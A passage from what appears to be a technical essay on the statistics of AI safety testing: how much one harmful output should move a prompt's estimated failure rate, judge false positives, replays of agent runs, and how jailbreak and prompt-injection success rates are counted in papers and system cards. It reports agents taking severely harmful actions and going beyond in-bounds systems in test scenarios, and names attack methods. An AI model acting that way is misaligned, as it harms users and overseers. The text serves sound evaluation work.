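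A stop rate of 5.5% over ten actions doesn't show whether the model would have stopped eventually. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. But the decisions may be correlated. A model that has just justified continuing may keep using the same argument, in which case most of the replays that didn't stop within ten actions might never stop. Anthropic raises both possibilities and says it is unsure which is more likely. Longer replays could help distinguish them.

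#### Edited prefixes and a recreated scenario

Small edits to a prefix greatly changed how often the models stopped. When the researchers began the internal model's reasoning at action 1238 with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped in every replay. When they used a statement that the internet was simulated, it never stopped. It stopped in 14% of replays with a neutral statement, so inserting any text may have had some effect. Mythos 5 never stopped without a reminder of which systems were in bounds. It stopped in 90% of replays when the prefix ended with the reminder, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity came after the reminder.

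These experiments help identify what drives the behavior. But an edited prefix is a different prompt, so none of these rates measures how often the original run would have gone the same way. Macar and colleagues also found in their tests that sentences researchers wrote into a model's reasoning mostly changed its behavior less than sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated itself.

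The choice of restart point can change which model looks safer. Opus 5 looks much safer than Mythos 5 from action 67 but less safe from action 764. In both cases Opus 5 was continuing a history that another model had written, and Anthropic warns that such one-turn tests may not show how a model would behave if it had done the whole task itself.

The recreated scenario avoids this problem because each model starts from the beginning. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. But another AI system built the simulated environment and tried to draw out bad behavior, so the runs didn't share one fixed input. The 82% is closer to an average failure rate over the situations that system creates than to the p of the original test. Anthropic thinks a fixed environment would probably have given lower rates, and doesn't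 know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use.

The difference between the models is more certain than their individual failure rates. If each model had 150 independent runs, the standard errors would be 3 to 4 percentage points. But the runs may be correlated, since the same system set up all of them, and with a correlation of just 0.027, 150 runs would be as informative as 30 independent ones. The standard errors would then be 7 to 9 points, and the gap between Mythos 5 and the two newer models would still be more than four times its standard error. A tester who saw Mythos 5 fail on this kind of task should therefore expect a substantially lower failure rate from Mythos 5.1, and shouldn't treat a rerun on the newer model as a second sample from the same prompt.

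## When the flag may be wrong

The estimates so far assume that the first answer really was harmful. In most large tests, a classifier or another model judges the answers, and the tester knows only that an answer was flagged. When harmful answers are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the judge seldom makes mistakes.

### The chance that a flag is correct

A judge's true positive rate, t, is the share of harmful samples that it flags. Its false positive rate, f, is the share of safe samples that it flags. If a share μ of all samples is harmful, correct flags make up tμ of the samples and false flags make up f(1 − μ), so

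chance that a flag is correct = tμ / (tμ + f(1 − μ))

Suppose 0.1% of a model's outputs are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are harmful and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are correct.

Kucharski's *Small hallucinations, big problems* gives a similar example, in which a model searches the news for an event that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening on a given day. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, ten out of eleven of its alarms are false, not one in a hundred as the error rate might suggest.

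Reducing false positives makes flags more reliable by a much larger margin than catching more of the harm does. If the judge in the example caught every harmful output, the share of flags that are correct would rise only from 8% to 9%. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe outputs instead of 1%, the share would rise to 47%. For this reason, when Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules, it adjusts its judge's instructions to minimize false positives while keeping the true positive rate acceptable (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

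Some tests look for much rarer behavior. OpenAI had a judge model grade new answers to roughly 100,000 real conversations to detect problems that occur in as few as 0.001% of answers, which is one answer in the whole set. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers would produce about 1,000 false flags alongside that one real problem. A measurement like this needs a far lower false positive rate or a second check on every flag.

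The chance that a flag is correct depends on the prompts as well as the judge. For the skilled red-teamer described earlier, whose prompts get harmful answers about 15% of the time, 94% of the same judge's flags would be correct. This assumes that the judge wrongly flags only 1% of safe answers, as before, but answers to a red-teamer's prompts may be harder to judge.

### Updating on an unverified flag

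If the flag is correct, the estimate of the prompt failure rate p should be the one for a confirmed failure, μ + ρ(1 − μ). If the flag is false, the sample was safe, and the estimate should be μ(1 − ρ). Without knowing which, the tester averages the two. If c is the chance that the flag is correct, and the judge's error rates are the same for every prompt,

estimate after one flag = c(μ + ρ(1 − μ)) + (1 − c)μ(1 − ρ)

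In the running example, where 990 prompts fail on 0.1% of samples and 10 fail on 50%, the average failure rate is about 0.6%. With the same judge, the probability c that a flag is correct is 35%. The prompt's estimated failure rate is 42% if the flag is correct and 0.35% if it is wrong, so one unverified flag raises the estimate from about 0.6% to about 15%.

A flag is weaker evidence of a bad prompt than a confirmed failure is, because the judge also flags some harmless answers. A bad prompt is 500 times as likely as a good one to give a harmful answer. But the judge flags 45.5% of samples from a bad prompt and 1.1% from a good one, so a flag is only 42 times as likely from a bad prompt.

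| False positive rate, f | Chance that the flag is correct | Estimate of p after one flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 84% | 35% |
| 1% | 35% | 15% |
| 5% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

These figures are for a judge that catches 90% of harmful samples, but the weight of a flag depends only on the ratio of t, the share of harmful samples the judge flags, to f, the share of safe samples it flags. If a judge never flags safe samples, each flag counts as a confirmed failure, even if the judge misses most harmful samples.

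When a judge misses harmful outputs, this mainly weakens the evidence from unflagged answers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on a judge in commercial use with a true positive rate of about 20%, and warns that a near-zero flag rate from such a judge is weak evidence of the true rate of harmful outputs. If the judge in the running example caught only 20% of harmful samples, an unflagged answer would lower the estimate from 0.60% to 0.55%, while a confirmed safe answer would lower it to 0.35%.

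### How judge errors distort measured rates

The expected share of flagged samples is tμ + f(1 − μ). In the running example that is 1.5%, two and a half times the true average. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that judge errors can make two equally safe models appear to differ. In its example, both models fail half the time and the judge is right on 80% of each model's answers, but the expected flag rates are 46% and 60%.

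This can happen because accuracy combines two kinds of error. The example's figures imply that the judge catches 76% of one model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, while for the other model it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which other researchers found that their judges often mistook a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made that mistake with other models. So a tester needs t and f for the model under test, and can't safely infer them from a judge's published accuracy.

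A tester who knows both rates can solve the formula for μ:

μ = (flag rate − f) / (t − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable when t − f is small. When harm is rare, a small error in f also changes the estimate a lot, even with a good judge. In the running example, where the true f is 1%, a tester who put f at 1.2% would estimate an average failure rate of 0.38%, and one who put it at 0.8% would estimate 0.82%. People would have to label about 10,000 safe answers to measure f with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

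An easier way to update on a single flag is to have people check a random selection of the flags from the same test. The share they confirm is a direct estimate of c that doesn't require t or f.

### Four success rates from one experiment

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of judge can matter. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 100 times with identical wording. They counted how many requests got at least one successful answer, using three automated judges and an informal reading by one of the researchers.

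| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal manual inspection | about 42% |

Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Some answers that passed were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request. The same rule failed badly in another test, which translated requests into less common languages: it counted 144 of 150 cases as successes, while Qwen3 counted four. Many of the answers merely translated the request back into English.

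The percentages in the table are the share of requests for which at least one of 100 answers was judged harmful, so none of them estimates p, and they magnify small judge errors. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as harmful after scoring 50 safe answers to each, if its errors were independent. With 100 answers, the figure would be 63%. If the true rate is 42% and Qwen3 scored all 100 answers, a false positive rate of 0.15% per answer would be enough to produce its 50%.

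But the manual figure is uncertain, because it rests on one person's judgment without fixed criteria, and the study has no independent labels for individual answers. The judges also measure different things, since an answer can avoid a refusal phrase without giving useful help. No judge was always the strictest. On requests framed as fiction, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while Qwen3 found 56. The result is good evidence that a flag means little until we know what the judge counts as harmful, but much weaker evidence about how often each judge is wrong.

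### Why a second flag may not confirm the first

A tester with one flag might draw a new sample from the same prompt and run the judge on it. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers on every prompt, a second flag is strong evidence, raising the estimate in the running example from 15% to 47%.

False positives often cluster on particular prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, which includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They found that only one of its ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. A judge that treats any helpful answer to these prompts as harmful will repeatedly produce false positives on them. Dobi and colleagues found that experts usually judged Pinterest's false positives to be borderline rather than innocuous, which suggests that prompts about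 borderline subjects will produce more false positives than other prompts.

Suppose all the false positives in the running example come from 20 of the 990 good prompts, and the judge flags half of the safe answers to those 20. The overall false positive rate is still about 1%, and one flag still raises the estimate to 15%. But a second flag on a fresh sample lowers it slightly to 14%, because the judge flags 45% of samples from the bad prompts and 50% of samples from those 20 good ones. More flags therefore can't show that a prompt is bad.

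After a first flag, 46% of fresh samples would also be flagged, which the tester could easily mistake for confirmation that the prompt fails about half the time. Most of those flags would be false. If the errors were spread evenly, only 14% of fresh samples would be flagged, but those flags would be much stronger evidence of real failures.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at one, which raises the chance that at least one is harmful. However, the same paper found that judges' accuracy varied a lot between requests, and that on some requests several judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. More flags would help very little on those requests.

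### Three ways to check a flag

To check a flag, a tester can run the judge again on the same output, give that output to a different judge or a person, or draw a fresh sample. For each check, the table gives the estimate of p in the running example if the result is a second flag. The last column assumes that a judge repeats its own errors on the same text, that a second judge makes the same errors, and that false positives cluster on the 20 lookalike prompts.

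| Check | What it tests | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if errors repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same judge, same output | Whether the verdict was random noise | 41% | 15% |
| Different judge, same output | Whether the first judge erred in its own way | 41% | 15% |
| Careful person, same output | Whether this sample is harmful | 42% | 42% |
| Same judge, fresh sample | Whether the prompt often gets flagged | 47% | 14% |
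| Careful person, fresh sample | Whether the prompt fails again | 50% | 50% |

#### The same judge again

Judges sometimes change their verdict when rerun on the same input. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on one benchmark of answer quality gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

Larsen could measure this noise in safety verdicts because some of his models' answers were identical, so any difference in their labels had to come from the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled the two answers differently in 0.44% of identical pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Among prompts with five identical answers at temperature 0, it gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen. Most answers in his data were refusals, which are usually easy to label, so the noise on flagged answers is probably higher.

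A flag is unreliable if the verdict changes when the judge judges the output again, but an unchanged verdict may still be wrong, because the judge can make the same mistake twice.

#### A different judge or a person

Larsen also compared Haiku's labels with those of Llama 3.1 70B on 35,005 answers. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of them, but in four fifths of all cases both had labeled the answer a refusal. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 2,915 answers that Haiku labeled full compliance, Llama agreed on only 1,417, or 49%, and called 940 refusals. Haiku agreed with 72% of Llama's 1,955 full-compliance labels and called only six of those answers refusals. No person labeled these answers, so the comparison can't show which judge was right, but it does show that overall agreement is a poor measure of agreement on flags.

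Such disagreement seems to be common. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tested six judges on about 350 safety prompts and found that they often gave conflicting verdicts on the same input.

Agreement between judges can mislead too, because they often make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the formula for effective sample size and found that the verdicts of nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally good independent judges would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed. Human raters were more independent, equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes by the same measure. The main task was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so the figures may differ for judging harmful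 content.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests almost exactly the situation a tester with one flag is in. People relabeled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and the researchers ran four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. The set contained no obvious refusals, which made the task unusually hard, but reviewing flags with a second judge is the same task. Each judge did far worse than usual on answers that the other three all got wrong, with one judge's accuracy falling from 54% to 17%.

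A person is therefore the better check on a flagged output, though people also make mistakes. In the running example, if a reviewer is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, a flag they confirm is correct 91% of the time, and the estimate rises to 38% instead of 42%. Two careful reviewers may also disagree about what the policy forbids in borderline cases, and then p depends on whose reading the tester adopts.

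#### A fresh sample

A fresh sample from the same prompt is only weak evidence about whether the original flag was correct. In the running example, if a person reads the new answer and finds it safe, the estimated failure rate drops from 15% to 9%, but the chance that the flag was correct only falls from 35% to 24%, because even a bad prompt gives a safe answer half the time. A tester who discards the flag at this point may be discarding a real failure. Reading the original answer would have settled whether the flag was correct.

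## Counting by prompt and by sample

The same set of answers can give several failure rates, even if a careful reviewer has checked every flag, depending on whether the tester counts harmful answers or the prompts that produced them. Researchers often call all of these rates the "attack success rate", so a tester who wants to take μ from a published result first has to find out which one it is.

### Four rates from the same prompts

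In the running example, 990 prompts each fail on 0.1% of their samples and 10 each fail on 50%. The table gives four failure rates for this set.

| Rate | Formula | Running example | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per sample | E[p] | 0.6% | How much harm to expect in ordinary use |
| Any-of-100 | E[1 − (1 − p)^100] | 10.4% | How exposed the model is to someone who keeps trying |
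| All-of-5 | E[p^5] | 0.03% | How reliably the failure repeats |
| Share of prompts with p above 10% | P(p > 10%) | 1% | How many prompts need repair |

The average failure rate across prompts gives the expected harm only if it weights each prompt by how often people send it. A prompt that fails on 0.1% of samples produces about 1,000 harmful answers if users send it a million times, while one that fails on half of samples produces about five if they send it ten times.

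The any-of-k rate matters when one harmful answer is enough for an attacker. Someone who tries each of the 1,000 prompts 100 times will get a harmful answer from about 104 of them, or 10.4%, and 94 of those are good prompts with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. This 10.4% is 17 times the share of samples that are harmful and 10 times the share of prompts that are badly broken. It also means little without k, since the rate is 2% for 10 samples and 64% for 1,000.

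For a given average failure rate per sample, the any-of-k rate is lowest if each prompt either always fails or never fails, and highest if all prompts fail equally often. With an average of 0.6% and 100 samples per prompt, the any-of-k rate can be anywhere from 0.6% to 45%.

A developer trying to reproduce a failure, or a criminal who needs the same request to work every time, cares more about the all-of-k rate. This rate falls quickly as k grows, because even a bad prompt in the running example fails five times in a row only 3% of the time. The all-of-k rates can also be used to calculate the updated estimates from earlier sections. Dividing the all-of-2 rate, 0.25%, by μ gives the estimate after one failure, 42%. Dividing the all-of-3 rate by the all-of-2 rate gives the estimate after two failures in two samples, 50%.

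The number of prompts to repair depends on the failure-rate threshold. In the running example, any threshold from 0.1% to just under 50% selects the same 1% of prompts, but real failure rates rarely leave such a wide gap. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.6% of Angell and colleagues' requests when it gave one greedy answer to each, and on 74% within 10,000 samples, so the developer would have to decide how rare a failure can be and still be worth fixing.

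A fitted curve can be right for one of these rates and wrong for another. Feng and colleagues give a formula for the any-of-k rate when p follows a Beta distribution. It is equivalent to multiplying the chances of a safe answer on each successive sample, given that all earlier ones were safe:

any-of-k rate = 1 − β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

The Beta distribution that matched the running example's estimate after one failure gives an any-of-100 rate of about 4%, less than half the true 10.4%.

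### What changes with more samples

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sent 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench to two small open models. They drew five samples per prompt, then 150 in a separate run.

| Model | Samples per prompt | Harmful samples | Prompts with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 5 | 0.63% | 84 (1.5%) |
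| Gemma 3n E4B | 150 | 0.63% | 290 (5.1%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | 7.50% | 771 (13.5%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 150 | 7.54% | 1,554 (27.3%) |

The average failure rate barely changed, while the number of prompts that had failed at least once more than tripled for Gemma and doubled for Qwen. If every prompt had been equally likely to fail on Gemma, 61% would have failed at least once in 150 samples, but only 5.1% did.

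Together, the two counts show roughly how far one failure should move the estimate. If the prompts with at least one failure failed m times on average in n samples, then by the pair-counting formula from earlier, the estimate after one failure is at least (m − 1)/(n − 1). It equals this value if those prompts all failed equally often and is higher otherwise. In the five-sample run, Gemma's failing prompts failed about 2.1 times each, so one failure raises the estimate from 0.63% to at least 28%. This real test has almost the same average failure rate as the running example, and the jump is similarly large.

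However, the judge's flags are unverified. One of the researchers relabelled 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and confirmed about 81% of the flags among them. If false flags cluster on particular prompts, they will inflate the 28%.

In his earlier paper, Broadwater writes that testing with one or a few samples "systematically underestimates operational failure risk". This is true of the chance of at least one failure over many uses, but not of μ, because single samples estimate μ correctly on average, as the stable rates in the table suggest. A small test will still usually miss rare failures. With 50 prompts, one sample each and an average failure rate of 0.6%, the tester sees no failures 74% of the time.

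Nguyen and colleagues sent their 50 requests to Llama 2 7B once each, and none of their three judges flagged an answer. When they collected 100 answers per request, Qwen3 flagged at least one answer for half of the requests. These results are compatible. If each of those 25 requests failed once in 100 answers, the average failure rate would be 0.5%, and a single pass over all 50 requests would find no failures 78% of the time.

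More samples also help a developer choose which prompts to test next. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the prompts with no failures in five samples by their similarity in meaning to prompts that had failed. Prompts in the top tenth were 2.4 times as likely as average to fail in the deeper run for Qwen, and 1.7 times for Gemma. A failure on one prompt is therefore some evidence about similar prompts, so a developer looking for prompts to repair has reason to sample those next.

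### One average with many any-of-k rates

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much the any-of-k rate can change without a change in the average. They sent 100 harmful prompts to two versions of Llama 2 under 49 settings, which varied the temperature and how many candidate tokens the model could choose from. They drew 49 samples per prompt under each setting. The share of harmful samples stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rose as the settings allowed more randomness.

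At higher temperatures, many prompts that had failed often did so less, while more of the prompts that had almost never failed began to fail occasionally. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average. However, a prompt whose failure rate drops from 100% to 80% is still almost certain to fail at least once in 49 tries, while one whose rate rises from 0% to 5% becomes very likely to.

For example, suppose that at a low temperature 20% of prompts always fail and the rest never do. The average and the any-of-49 rate are both 20%, and one failure raises the estimate for its prompt to 100%. If at a higher temperature the first group fails on 80% of samples and the rest on 5%, the average is still 20%. The any-of-49 rate is now 94%, but one failure raises the estimate only to 65%. Someone who keeps trying is therefore more likely to get a harmful output at the higher temperature, while a single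 failure is weaker evidence about its prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the change in their data as a rise in entropy, meaning that the prompts' failure rates were spread over more values. The variance σ² may well have fallen at the same time, as it does in this example.

Chouldechova and colleagues designed the experiment to examine a published comparison of two ways of attacking Llama 2 13B. The first, Generation Exploitation, drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and had a scoring model pick the most harmful-looking one. It succeeded on 89% of requests. The second, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, spent 500 steps searching for a string of characters to add to each request, then drew a single answer, and succeeded on 31%. The paper concluded that the first method was more effective. But a request that gets a harmful answer on 1% of samples has a 98% chance of getting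 at least one in 392, so the comparison can't show which method makes any one answer more likely to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give the second method 392 tries, using the strings it produced during its search.

Resampling alone can look like a strong attack. In another published study, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 31% of 160 unmodified requests with one sample each, and the best of 17 attacks succeeded on 88% with about 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2 and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of them. They used a different judge, and 50 answers give a judge more chances to flag a harmless one by mistake, so the 83% may be well above the true rate. The result is still a good reason to compare any attack that gets 50 tries with 50 plain resamples.

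Changing the number of tries per request can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested the model Vicuna with one attack that repeatedly rewrites the request and another that wraps it in science fiction. The rewriting attack won by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 answers per request and the other only one. When both could draw at most five, the rewriting attack lost by 50 points, although the researchers had also cut the number of separate searches it ran from five to one, which may explain part of the drop.

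### Treating samples as separate cases

The opposite mistake is to count every sample as an independent case. A tester who draws 100 samples from each of 1,000 prompts has 100,000 answers, but they contain far less information about μ than one answer to each of 100,000 prompts would.

To see how much less, let v be the variance of one harmful-or-safe outcome, μ(1 − μ). Two samples from the same prompt have a covariance of ρv. The sum of k samples from one prompt contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, so the variance of their average is

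v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Averaging over N independently chosen prompts divides this by N. The Nk samples are therefore worth as much as

Nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size from earlier, with ρ in place of r because the prompts now differ. The table applies it to 1,000 prompts from the running example, where ρ is about 0.41.

| Samples per prompt | Total samples | Worth in independent samples |
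|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 2,400 |

Drawing more samples from the same prompts cannot raise the effective sample size above N/ρ, which is also about 2,400. A tester who treated the 100,000 samples as independent would report a 95% interval for μ of about 0.55% to 0.65%. The correct interval is roughly 0.3% to 0.9%, because the main uncertainty is how many bad prompts happened to be in the test.

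This loss matters only for conclusions about other prompts. If the tester cares only about these 1,000 prompts, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, and 100,000 samples measure their average failure rate to within about 0.04 percentage points.

In *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), Ted Sanders of OpenAI says that even the "sample size" is ambiguous when, for example, a science test has 150 questions and 10 samples per question. If ρ were 0.41, those 1,500 answers would give about as much information as 320 independent ones. Engineers at the job-search company Indeed estimated ρ for several models on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions, and got values from about 0 to 0.9, so a tester shouldn't assume a value.

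Indeed recommends an interval that needs no separate estimate of ρ. The tester draws prompts at random from the test with replacement, keeps all of each prompt's samples together, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. In Indeed's simulations with 200 inputs and five answers to each, these intervals contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time. The method works less well when a few bad prompts cause most of the failures. A random set of 100 prompts from the running example has a 37% chance of containing none of the bad ones, and resampling that set can't add them.

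### Benchmarks that sample once

Larsen points out that safety benchmarks typically sample each prompt once and label it as refused or answered. In the running example, this would label about six of the 1,000 prompts unsafe, five of them bad and one good. Six in 1,000 is a good estimate of μ, but those six prompts are a poor list of what to repair because they include only half of the bad ones. A developer who completely fixed all six would only lower the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.35%.

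Larsen recommends one sample per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten if the test mixes temperatures. He wants the label to match the majority of a prompt's answers, which none of the four rates measures. If a prompt fails on 10% of samples, most of its answers are safe, and three samples will show no failure 73% of the time. In Indeed's simulations, when a model was right on 70% of single answers, intervals based on the majority of five answers never contained 70%, because the majority is right more often than a single answer.

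*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three samples per prompt at temperature 0 to represent conventional shallow testing. Answers at temperature 0 are so often identical that the second and third samples may add little information.

### What system cards count

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's published report on the model's abilities and safety tests, gives a clear case where one sample per prompt is enough. Before release, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model generate a new final answer for each, and scored the results with an automatic grader. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. Because the conversations come from real use, common requests get more weight, and each additional sample is best drawn from a new conversation. The result supports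 a forecast of about 86,000 flagged answers per billion turns, if the grader is right and use stays similar.

It doesn't show how much one harassing answer should change the estimated failure rate for the conversation that produced it, because that also depends on how much failure rates differ between conversations. The card also reports error rates on a set of deliberately difficult conversations, with a warning that they don't represent ordinary traffic.

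Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that 97.84% of responses to single harmful requests were harmless, compared with 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the drop came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time. A tester who sees a failure on such a request should start from that category's failure rate rather than the overall rate of about 2%.

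The card's longer tests count whole conversations, and a conversation passes only if the model responds appropriately throughout. On suicide and self-harm, the model passed 94% of conversations, compared with 99.58% of single requests. Some of that gap would appear even if the model behaved equally well on every turn, because a longer conversation gives it more chances to fail. The tests also differ in difficulty and grading, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model gets worse as a conversation goes on. The choice of unit also affects incident counts, since Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents were seven runs, four of them from a single test.

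For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, the card gives both the success rate per attempt and the share of the attacker's goals achieved at least once in 200 attempts. When the model was operating a computer with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, these were 0.43% and 21.43%. If every goal had been equally easy, the second figure would have been about 58%. The percentages fit 12 successes in 2,800 attempts, spread over three of 14 goals. If those are the counts, 21.43% is a very uncertain estimate for other goals. The attacker also adjusted each attempt to earlier results, so these were not 200 samples from one prompt.

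OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise uses two counts, in neighbouring sections. For attempts to talk the model out of its safety training over several turns, it reports how often the model stays safe in all n attacks, which is one minus an any-of-n rate. For prompt injection, it reports the average share of single queries that the model resisted, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, leaving a failure rate of 0.21% per query. With 100 independent queries per scenario, the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack could be anywhere from 0.21% to 19%, so a reader can't convert one count into the other to compare the two sections.

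A system card is most informative when it gives both counts for the same attempts. Professional red-teamers attacked Claude Opus 4.6 ten times in each of 148 web-browsing environments, and Anthropic reports that they succeeded in 45.81% of attempts and at least once in 80.41% of environments. In the environments where they succeeded at least once, they therefore averaged 5.7 successes in ten attempts. This means that after one success, the estimated chance that another attempt in the same environment succeeds is at least 52%. For Mythos Preview, the card gives only the share of environments with a success, which was one in 148, so readers can't tell whether attacks in that environment succeeded once in ten attempts or all ten times.

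## Measuring the rate after a first failure

After one harmful answer, a tester can learn a lot from a few reruns of the same prompt. In the running example, where 990 prompts fail on 0.1% of samples and 10 fail on 50%, ten safe reruns cut the estimated failure rate from 42% to about 0.35%. Ten reruns provide almost no information about rarer failures. Measuring those takes either far more samples or a cleverer method.

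### A procedure for rerunning

1. Confirm the flag. A person reads the original answer and decides whether it is harmful, because reruns can't settle that.
2. Record how the failure turned up, including how many samples the tester drew, from how many prompts, and whether anyone reworded the prompt along the way.
3. Fix the settings and the starting point. The reruns need the same model version, system prompt, temperature and tools as the first sample. For an agent, the tester also has to choose between starting over and restarting from a saved point, since these measure different rates.
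4. Choose the number of reruns in advance, draw them with new seeds and no cache, and judge them by the standard used for the first answer.
5. Report the reruns as a count, such as 3 failures in 20, and report the discovery sample separately.

Measuring the failure rate requires counting harmful responses, rather than prompts that produced at least one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had drawn five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card didn't give the number of bad responses. So 1.2% of prompts failed at least once, but the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

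### How quickly reruns outweigh the prior

In the running example, a bad prompt gets a safe answer half the time, and a good one almost always does. Each safe rerun therefore roughly halves the odds that the prompt is bad. Those odds are about 5 to 1 after the first failure, and ten safe reruns bring them down to about 1 to 200.

| Safe reruns after the first failure | Chance that the prompt is bad | Estimated failure rate |
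|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 42% |
| 1 | 72% | 36% |
| 3 | 39% | 19% |
| 5 | 14% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.35% |
| 20 | 0.0005% | 0.1% |

If two or more of the ten reruns fail, the prompt is almost certainly bad. If exactly one fails, the estimate stays at 42%, because the new failure and the nine safe answers almost cancel out. But good and bad prompts would each produce exactly one failure only about 1% of the time, whereas a prompt with a failure rate of 10% would do so 39% of the time. The tester should therefore suspect that the prior is wrong and that some prompts have failure rates between 0.1% and 50%.

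A Beta prior allows for such prompts. If the prior was Beta(α, β) before the first failure, and k of m reruns then fail, the estimate is

(α + 1 + k) / (α + β + 1 + m)

The prior has the same weight as α + β samples. For the Beta distribution that matches the running example's mean and spread, α + β is about 1.4, so two reruns outweigh the prior. After ten safe reruns, this prior gives an estimate of 8%, far above the 0.35% in the table, because it allows for prompts that fail on a few percent of samples. A tester who isn't sure that failure rates fall into two groups should probably use the Beta estimate, which declines more slowly.

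When all the reruns are safe, the estimate depends heavily on whether the tester counts the discovery sample. After 100 safe reruns, the same Beta prior gives about 1% with that sample and 0.008% without it. The 1% figure is right if the failure came from a single sample of a randomly chosen prompt, and the 0.008% figure is right if someone sampled the prompt until it failed and didn't record the number of tries. The tester therefore needs both the record from step 2 and the separate counts from step 5.

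### What safe reruns can rule out

A tester can also set an upper limit on the prompt failure rate p without any prior. If the reruns are independent, all m of them are safe with probability (1 − p)^m. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For small p the probability is close to e^(−pm), and e^(−3) is about 5%, so

95% upper bound after m safe reruns ≈ 3/m

This is known as the rule of three. It gives a one-sided bound. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows only 2.5% error at each end, so its upper limit is higher, at about 3.7/m. The rule is slightly too high for small m, giving 30% instead of 26% for ten reruns. According to Broadwater, three or fewer samples don't rule out failures, and the exact upper bound after three safe reruns is still 63%.

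The bound is an upper limit on p, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, describes how using such a bound as an estimate can overstate the frequency of side effects that come to light only after a drug goes on sale. Regulatory guidance has companies assign these side effects a frequency with the rule of three, from trials in which no patient had them. Similarly, a tester in the running example who reported 26% after ten safe reruns would overstate the estimate by a factor of about 75.

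The table shows how likely a run of safe answers is at different failure rates.

| Reruns, all safe | 95% upper bound on p | Chance if p is 50% | Chance if p is 1% | Chance if p is 0.1% | Chance if p is 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
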